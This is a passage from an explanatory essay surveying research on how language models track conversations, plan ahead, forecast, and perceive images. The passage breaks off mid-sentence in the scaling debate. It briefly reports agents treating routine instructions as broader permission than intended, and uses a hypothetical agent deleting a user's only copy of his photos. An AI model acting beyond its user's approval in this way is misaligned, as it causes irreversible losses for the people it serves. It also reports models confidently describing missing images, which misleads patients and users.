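The second model could be misled in the same way. When it was given the first model's replies while working out what the user wanted, results on two of three tasks were worse than if it had done nothing. Telling it to ignore those replies didn't close the gap, so the researchers had to remove them.

People building a shared understanding usually check a guess before relying on it. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. But when Laban and colleagues added a line to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by only about one point.

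### Reminders, summaries and notes

The simplest remedy is to repeat the request. Laban and colleagues tried repeating all the earlier details in every message and, separately, listing everything once at the end. Tack and colleagues restated the current request at every turn in conversations where the user switched between database tasks.

| Remedy | Model | No reminder | With reminder | Everything in one message |
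|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat earlier details every turn | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| List everything at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| Restate the current request every turn | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 75 | 80 |

The list at the end has an unfair advantage, because it came with a message saying the earlier answers were wrong, and it gave the model another try. Even so, GPT-4o scored only 76.6 with it, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list in a new conversation. This difference fits the idea that the old answers interfere with the new one. Forgetting can't explain it, since the last message contained all the details. The reminders for GPT-5.5 were also ideal, because they came from a program that had access to exactly what the user wanted at each point.

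Whether a summary helps depends on what it leaves out. In the experiments with GPT-5-mini, a faithful summary of the whole conversation didn't produce the same gain as a description based only on the user's messages, presumably because the summary preserved the model's mistakes.

Leaving out everything the model said can be much worse. In a test based on telephone customer service, agents that lost all their own earlier messages solved none of the problems, because those messages contained the results of their tool calls. An agent might tell a customer to restart a phone, forget, and say it again. Priya would have a similar problem if the model forgot the two menus it had just helped her choose. The more selective method scored 7 to 12 points below keeping the whole conversation. With only three runs, that difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

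Keeping a model's earlier reasoning can also help. OpenAI warns developers that if they edit the earlier part of a conversation, GPT-6.2 loses the reasoning it had written up to then. Its answers may get worse, and it may use tokens repeating work. In the study that used GPT-5-mini, the second model also had an external memory, a file of up to 1,500 words where it could save lessons from one problem for the next. Any benefit was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

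Developers can also train models to keep track of context better. Chen and colleagues trained four open models to respond to a long conversation as they would to a single message containing the final version of the request. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes similar training on five open models and concludes that it can largely close the gap for requests revealed bit by bit. In both cases the models learned from their own answers to complete requests, so they already had the skill the task required.

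Users can get much of the same benefit by asking the chatbot to collect everything they have said into one request, then checking that request and pasting it into a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend this but admit it is cumbersome. It also works only once people know what they want, and many start the conversation to work that out.

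## Foresight: planning and anticipating consequences

Foresight is about what an action will lead to, unlike context tracking, which is about what has already happened. It covers several abilities, and a model that is good at one may be bad at another. A woman who is moving house might use four of them in one morning. She knows how a sentence will end before she starts it. She works out that the wardrobe has to leave the bedroom before the bed can. She notices, without being asked, that the movers' wet boots will ruin the carpet. She also estimates the chance of rain on Saturday.

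### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that writes one token at a time can plan what it will say later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

At the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features are patterns in the model's internal activity that the researchers could match to a concept, such as a word or a sound. Anthropic had guessed that the model worked roughly by writing sensible words until it reached the end of the line and only then looking for a rhyme.

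To test whether those features influenced the line, the researchers changed them. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only when they did it at the line break. So the model was using a choice it had made before it began the line. They found such choices in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

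Model size seems to matter. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that small open models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features did change the last word in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words before it didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and let the unaltered model finish the line, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) gives a contrary example, in which steering a nine-billion-parameter model towards words like "light" also changes the earlier words in the line.

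Even without these experiments, the argument from single tokens has a flaw. The probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This holds for every way of producing text, including that of a poet who always picks the last word first, so writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. But a plan for a rhyme a few words ahead is modest, and little goes wrong if it fails.

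### A plan for three blocks

AI researchers usually mean something more demanding by planning. They describe a situation, or state, as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. If s is the current state, an action a is possible when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

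A plan is a series of possible actions that ends in a state where the goal is met. Advice to walk to the car wash fails because washing the car has a precondition, that the car is at the car wash, which walking doesn't meet. A planner must also predict the state each action will produce, which is one reason the AI researcher Yann LeCun wants to build systems around world models.

The standard test is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

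| Action | Why it is possible | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | nothing is on C, and the hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| Put down C | the hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | nothing is on B, and the hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | the hand holds B, and nothing is on C | A on the table, B on C |
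| Pick up A | nothing is on A, and the hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
| Stack A on B | the hand holds A, and nothing is on B | A on B, B on C |

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the order matters. Someone who starts by putting A on B can do so in four actions, but must then take A off again before moving B onto C. Foresight here means noticing this before picking up A.

### Retrieving a plan or making one

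Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that models on their own can neither make nor check plans. They think a model has absorbed a huge number of plans and retrieves something close to what the user wants. That can be good enough for a wedding plan, because a person will sort out the clashes between the caterer and the band, but not when one action destroys what another needs and nobody is there to fix it.

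Their evidence comes partly from PlanBench, a benchmark they built in 2022. A conventional planning program follows preconditions and effects, so it doesn't care what the actions are called. If models plan in the same way, new names shouldn't matter to them either. The researchers therefore gave models 600 Blocksworld problems, and then the same kind of problem with misleading names for everything, as if "stack" had become "sing". These are the numbers solved without a worked example:

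| | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |

Most people would probably find the disguised version harder too, but a fall from 356 to 0 is difficult to explain if the model was working through preconditions.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct answers it had already found. The researchers therefore recommend having the model suggest plans and a separate, reliable program check them.

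OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, later that year. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), from the same group, called o1's results "a quantum improvement", though still far from perfect. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. So even the leading critics soon limited their claim about retrieval to models that don't reason first.

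### Towers and river crossings

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that reasoning models have a hard limit too. The paper used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight.

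Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did well on short versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the researchers had counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. Lawsen also pointed out that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. When asked to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

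The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those versions. But they replied that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Saving space might explain why a model would stop at move 40, but not why it would make an illegal move there. Asking for a program tests a different ability, since the usual program for the disk puzzle is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

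*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, but it got 100 pairs across the river with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. For the river puzzle, at least, the number of moves didn't predict difficulty well.

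Even a small error rate per move also makes long puzzles hard to complete. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n moves with probability pⁿ. For eight disks, 99% accuracy per move gives a success rate of about 8%, while 99.9% gives about 77%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues on this basis that small improvements in accuracy should let models complete much longer tasks. It also reports that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, so real mistakes aren't independent.

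A collapse at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi therefore needn't be a permanent limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of models that completed more than a million steps, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. This shows accuracy more than foresight, because anyone who knows the procedure can solve the puzzle without thinking ahead.

### How current models plan

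In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. They also replaced all the names with random strings. A program checked every plan. The table includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the field's 2023 competition.

| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
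|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains despite the random strings, so it may have remembered something useful about them. But in the four it never recognised, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. This is strong evidence that models can do more than retrieve plans by their familiar wording. Conventional planners are far cheaper to run, and they did much better in some domains. On problems about planetary rovers, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

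PlanBench has become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four PlanBench tasks. One of these was disguised Blocksworld, in which Claude 3 Opus had solved no problems, compared with 356 in the undisguised version. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but solved every problem in three of the four tasks when it worked within a system designed for planning.

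The names used in a planning problem still affect many models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld and saw a model's share of valid plans fall from 67.5% to 40.0%. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained one model to invent names that would confuse another. The invented names could cut planning success by more than 70%, even in systems designed to make planning more reliable. The test is deliberately unfair, but it shows that a model can be able to plan and still depend heavily on what the words usually mean.

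### Games without instructions

A planning problem specifies what every action does, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026, gives players no rules and no stated goal. They have to try things, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's results for November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models score far lower; Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.82%.

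Part of the jump came from better memory, so some of what had looked like poor planning was lost context. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best score there was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had noticed the same effect with GPT-5.6 in July, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

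The number of actions is better evidence of foresight than the score, because a player who tries everything will eventually find many solutions by chance. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, its notes included sequences of moves worked out in advance, written in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

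ARC Prize warns that these games are much simpler than the real world. The same action always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal.

### The only copy of the photos

None of these tests would detect the ruined carpet, because they check only whether a plan can be carried out and reaches its goal. Suppose the goal for the man who wanted more space on his laptop is "20 gigabytes free". A program that checks plans would accept deleting the folder with his holiday photos, because the folder exists and deleting it frees the space. It would accept this plan even though the photos would be lost.

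To reject deleting the man's photos to free up space, the model has to consider that he probably wants to keep them, that he has no other copy and that he can't get them back. None of this was stated, and neither was the need to have the car at the car wash. The mistake of walking to the car wash is obvious at once because the car stays dirty, but the man gets the space he wanted and may not miss his photos until much later.

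A fair test would need matched pairs, like the couch and the lamp, with one version where the man has a backup and one where he doesn't. A model with foresight would delete the folder in the first version and stop in the second. If researchers tested only the second, a model that refused to delete anything would look very safe.

Accidents in real use are harder to interpret, because an agent may correctly predict what its action will do but wrongly believe that the user would approve. Better prediction of consequences wouldn't fix that mistake. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than anyone meant to give, but that alone doesn't show that the agents lacked foresight.

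Developers can reduce the need for foresight by always requiring approval for some actions, as OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6.2 does for destructive or irreversible ones. This works well for deleting files, which is easy to recognise as destructive, but less well for sending an email that looks harmless and gives away a surprise party.

### Forecasting events

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

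The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between always assigning a 68% probability to what actually happens and always assigning 72%. By April 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

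The superforecasters, however, last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. Because people and current models answered different questions, the institute has to adjust the scores statistically, and it admits that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

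*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. None had reliably beaten that price, and most would have done better by copying it. A model might therefore match the superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the market price it was given.

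A comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus puts people slightly ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals. The 31 is extrapolated from earlier results, with an allowance for software that helps models forecast. The evidence as a whole suggests that the best systems are close to the best people, but it doesn't settle who is ahead. It also concerns events that the forecaster has no part in, so a model could be excellent at predicting elections and still not consider the consequences of its own actions, such as deleting a folder.

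### Long paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Such a large rise probably means that agents have become better at planning, since a bad decision early in a long project can spoil everything after it. But the projects also require an agent to understand the client's brief, use the right software, see what its work looks like and judge whether it is good. We can't tell from the score which of these abilities improved most, or which causes the remaining failures.

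An agent can also make up for poor foresight by trying things out. If it makes ten versions of a layout and keeps the best, it gets the same credit as a designer who knew from the start which one would work. This is fine for a layout because the nine rejected versions do no harm, but it doesn't help with an action that the agent can take only once.

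## Perception: what models see and what they guess

An agent that makes ten versions of a layout can pick the best one only if it can tell what they look like. The exam with the coffee mugs gives some support to critics who say that models perceive poorly, but a wrong answer about a picture doesn't show where the mistake happened. To find that out, we need to know what reaches the model.

### From letters and photos to vectors

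A model receives each token as a number rather than as letters, and uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token. Suppose someone asks how often "p" occurs in "unhappiness". A person can look at the word and count two, but if the model gets it as "un", "h" and "appiness", both p's are inside the last token. The model can answer if it has learned the spelling of that token from other text. It can also write the word out with a space after every letter, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count.

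Images go through more steps, and detail can disappear at each of them:

1. The system often shrinks the image. DeepSeek's V4 Flash reduces every picture to about 0.64 million pixels, according to IntuitionLabs. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would end up at roughly 920 by 690, and lettering 20 pixels high would be less than 5 pixels high.
2. The system cuts the image into small squares called patches.
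3. A vision encoder, a network that processes images, turns the patches into vectors. DeepSeek allows at most 384 tokens per image, so each has to cover about 1,700 pixels on average. Two lines that nearly touch may produce almost the same vectors as two that do.
4. The language model reads these vectors alongside the tokens of the question. It may give too little weight to the ones that matter.

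Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, tested encoders on small details in large images. All of them scored within 10 points of chance when they had to process the full image. These encoders have at most four billion parameters, so the ones in leading chatbots may do better.

Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models with and without one on the same data. Those with no part dedicated to vision understood images less well, even with as many extra parameters as an encoder would add.

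But other parts of the model besides the encoder can also make sense of a picture. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, put the colour values of a small image into a text file and asked GPT-6 Astra what it was. They didn't mention the image's width, so the model had to work out where each row of pixels ended. It correctly guessed that the image was probably the jack of spades. The image came from Wikipedia, so the model may have known it from its training data, but it still had to recognise it in a list of numbers.

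### Did it see the fifth leg?

Suppose a photo shows a dog with five legs and a model answers that the dog has four. The fifth leg may have been lost when the system shrank or encoded the photo. The language model may have failed to use information about the leg that was in the encoded vectors. Or the model may have recognised a dog and given the usual number of legs.

Researchers can check the encoder with a probe, like those that read the Othello board. If the probe can detect the fifth leg in the vectors, the encoder preserved that detail. They can then look at the wrong answers to see why the model miscounted. Errors from poor counting should sometimes be three or six, while errors from relying on the usual number of legs on a dog will nearly always be four.

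Another check is to ask the same question without the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as

r(img) = M(x, q) and r(∅) = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image and q the question. A single match proves little, because "four" is also a sensible guess about a dog nobody can see. But if a model does almost as well without the pictures over hundreds of questions, its score says little about its eyesight.

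### Circles, stripes and legs

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on simple drawings, asking, for example, whether two circles overlapped, which letter of a word had a ring around it, or how many paths joined two stations on a small map. The models got 58% right on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 78%. The researchers expected people to get everything right but didn't report a measured score for them.

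The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. In two small open models, probes trained on the encoder's vectors solved two of the tasks at least 99% of the time. So at least in those models, the encoder had kept the necessary detail and the language model had failed to use it. However, a probe is trained to answer only one question, which is easier than answering any question, as the language model must.

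In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how much prior knowledge affects models' answers about pictures. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original pictures correctly but got only 17% right on the altered ones. When they had to count the legs of altered animals, they got 2% right. About 76% of all their answers about the altered pictures matched what is normally true.

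A probe could identify the number of legs from the encoder's vectors 95% of the time, so the vectors still contained information about the extra legs. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38%, presumably because it made the subject less familiar. Adding an instruction to rely only on the image hardly helped. When Vo and colleagues included examples of five-legged pumas in the prompt, some models' responses expressed doubt that the examples were valid.

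People answering under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%, so altered pictures can fool people too. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did about as badly as the other models, but all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The missing X-ray

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from six popular benchmarks without telling the models. The four models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. At that rate, a model that normally gets 60% of the questions right would still get 42 to 48% right without them.

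Some of that is luck, since many of the questions are multiple choice. The wording of questions can also give answers away. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing the X-rays, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well, though this result doesn't prove that models ignore pictures when they have them.

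The models also rarely noticed that something was missing. In a separate test, they confidently described images that hadn't been provided more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to make diagnoses from missing medical images, melanoma was among its common answers. If a patient's photo failed to upload, the model could still diagnose melanoma.

*Seeing Is Solving* reports the opposite behaviour. Six models tried 376 maths problems that require the figure, and when it was missing they overwhelmingly refused to answer. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model can always name a common skin disease without seeing the image but can't calculate the area of a triangle without its measurements.

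### How models score in late 2026

At the start of 2026, models were far behind people on basic visual skills. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions that need little language, such as which line leads to which object. Adults got 94.1% right and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%. In a smaller comparison, the model was also about 20% behind six-year-olds. When counting blocks in a drawing of a 3D stack, people got 100% and the best model got 20.5%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. *KidVis* (2026) found a smaller gap: children aged six and seven scored 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3.

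*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with five other models in September. The human scores come from the benchmarks it used.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial relations in flat images | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
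| Telling fine details apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |

GPT-6 Astra has effectively solved the tests in the first two rows, but it is still clearly behind people at counting and recognition. It also has difficulty judging depth. Its 3D reconstructions had more than twice the error of a specialised system. *CueClash* (2026) reports that leading models judge 3D relations "close to the picture plane", meaning that they rely too much on where things are in the flat image.

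Video scores need particular caution, because models could partly answer two of the video benchmarks without seeing anything. Rasheed and colleagues also had models trace the outline of an object through a video, which is much harder to do by guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.5, compared with 91.0 for a specialised system, and no other general model scored above 58.

GPT-6 Astra looks much worse on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It was the best of eight models, but with three attempts at each question it got only 65.6% right at least once. On counting it got 27.5%, compared with 82.7 in the table above.

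Most of that difference probably comes from how Su and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that three people had all answered correctly, and then removed the ones that were too easy for models. This makes people look perfect and models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. A shopkeeper can't use either counting score to predict how often a model will miscount the boxes on a shelf, but both scores are a reason to check its count.

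### Zooming in and measuring

Current models can also run code to crop, enlarge or measure an image. Enlarging an image spreads the same detail over more patches, so the encoder can describe a small area with more vectors. Cropping removes the background, which helped with the altered logos and animals.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models with such tools on 161 questions about scientific images. In one, they had to find a faint protein spot, number 22, on a photo of a gel and estimate the protein's weight from a scale at the side. Three models went about it quite differently:

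- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once, looked at it and gave the right answer, 40 to 50 kilodaltons.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 cropped the area, increased the contrast, measured positions in pixels and calculated a weight of about 48.7, which led to the same answer.
- Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and drew reference lines, but answered 50 to 70. It seems to have measured the printed "22" instead of the spot next to it.

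Grok's mistake suggests that tools can't substitute for seeing, because code can measure a position precisely only after the model has recognised what to measure. Tools also help only if a model uses them. In the experiment with altered objects, o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of questions, and having them raised its accuracy by two points.

Models are unreliable even with tools. Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the scientific images, answering 64% of the questions correctly in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so for 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 45%, although both answered about three-quarters correctly at least once.

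It seems fair to count a model's success with tools as perceiving when what it sees guides what it does next, as it did for Claude with the gel. People use magnifying glasses and rulers too, and someone who puts a dot on each bird in a photo to count them has still seen the birds.

*SeeingEye* (2025), a harder case, describes a system in which a small vision model turns a picture into text and a language model that can't process images answers the question. On questions that required knowledge, the system beat a much larger model that could process images directly. The system as a whole perceives the picture, but the model that answers receives only a description. If that description leaves out the fifth leg, the language model can't recover it by reasoning.

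### What text teaches about the senses

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, argue that a model trained on text misses part of language. People take in the look or sound of a word along with its meaning, but a text model gets only the word's relations to other words. The researchers gave ChatGPT the names of a king and a goddess in Sumerian cuneiform. When they then gave it only the ends of the names, it seemed to describe the symbols they had removed.

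They also asked about palindromes, which read the same in both directions. ChatGPT wrongly accepted DARAR and rejected DARAD. This is weaker evidence, because a person could solve the problem by hearing the letters read aloud. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that logic would have been enough, so the mistake may have been in the reasoning. The models they tested also date from 2023, before chatbots commonly took in images. Models can even learn to read text from the shapes of its letters. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Wen (2026) trained models that receive a question only as pixels and write the answer on the same canvas.

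Models can also learn more about the senses from text than one might expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to rhyme "rabbit" with "grab it", although the two look different on the page and it had presumably never heard either. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a text model can also learn how colours relate to each other. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model. But this is knowledge of a map, which is very different from being able to judge whether a wardrobe will fit through a door.

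People who have been blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, which makes them an important comparison for language models. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 of them with sighted people in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). The two groups largely agreed about animals' size, shape and texture. They disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest of the tested features to put into words. The blind participants seemed to work out much of what they knew from an animal's family and habitat, rather than just remembering descriptions.

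So someone can know a great deal about how things look without ever having seen them. But this doesn't show that a mind can do without senses altogether, because blind people can still stroke a cat, hear where a dog is barking and ask their friends questions. A text-only model can do only something like asking questions, though it has read far more descriptions of animals than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

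Such knowledge is about what things are usually like, so a model can learn from it that dogs have four legs, but not how many legs the dog in a particular photo has.

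## Will larger models close the gaps, or are new methods needed?

A developer whose model miscounts a dog's legs can try to fix the error by training a larger model on more photos. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this approach will never lead to human-level intelligence, and he has told researchers to stop working on language models. The leading AI companies are investing heavily in the expectation that he is wrong. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the word "scaling" for several different things.

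### What gets bigger

Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data or computation to a known method. Developers can do this in at least four ways:

| What developers add | What changes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | The network is larger, or learns from more text and images | Larger models in the same family were usually better at interpreting silence and gestures |
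| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts more tasks and learns from more scores | Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming |
| Reasoning time | The model writes out more steps before it answers | Reasoning models handled most of the altered false-belief stories |
| Tools and memory | The model can run code, look things up or keep its notes | GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning |

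The effects of more reasoning time and a larger model are easy to confuse. If a chatbot recommends the fourth-floor flat when it answers at once and the ground-floor flat when it thinks for a minute, it may be using the same network both times. The better answer shows that more reasoning time helped, but not whether more parameters would.

What counts as "scaling" also changes over time. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, training a model to reason before it answered was a new method. Two years later, letting a model reason for longer counts as scaling. People who said in 2023 that planning would require a new method and people who said that language models would learn to plan can therefore both claim to have been right.

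### The argument in four premises

The case for new methods is easier to judge when its premises are written out:

1. Current models really do have these gaps.
2. The gaps don't shrink as models scale.
3. They come from the training objective or from the design of the network.
4. Another method removes that cause.

Anyone arguing that new methods are *needed* has to defend all four. Someone who expects the gaps to shrink anyway could still prefer a new method because it is cheaper.

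The evidence that the gaps still exist is stronger for some complaints than for others. GPT-6 Astra counts objects in pictures less accurately than people do, and GPT-5.5 still got lost when a user kept changing the task. The evidence on literal reading is older. The study of "if" sentences, for instance, used models from 2025, so the gap it found may have already closed.

The claim that gaps don't shrink with scale holds for only some kinds of scaling. Training models to reason made no difference to how they read "if", but it helped a lot with questions about false beliefs. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped within about six months, which disproves the claim for that test, but the cause is unclear because OpenAI changed many things at once. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. Families of open models come closest, but they are much weaker than the leading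 models.

A gap can also shrink too slowly to matter. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation halves a model's error rate. Getting from 16% to 1% then takes four such increases, or 10,000 times the computation, and most people would look for another method before using that much.

### A four-year-old and the internet

LeCun's argument is mostly about causes. According to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to build a rival approach at AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first round. He therefore has a financial interest in the answer, as do OpenAI and Anthropic.

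In the autumn of 2026, he kept returning to a comparison between a language model and a small child. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on one of his interviews, gives the numbers. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and each token takes up about three bytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. So:

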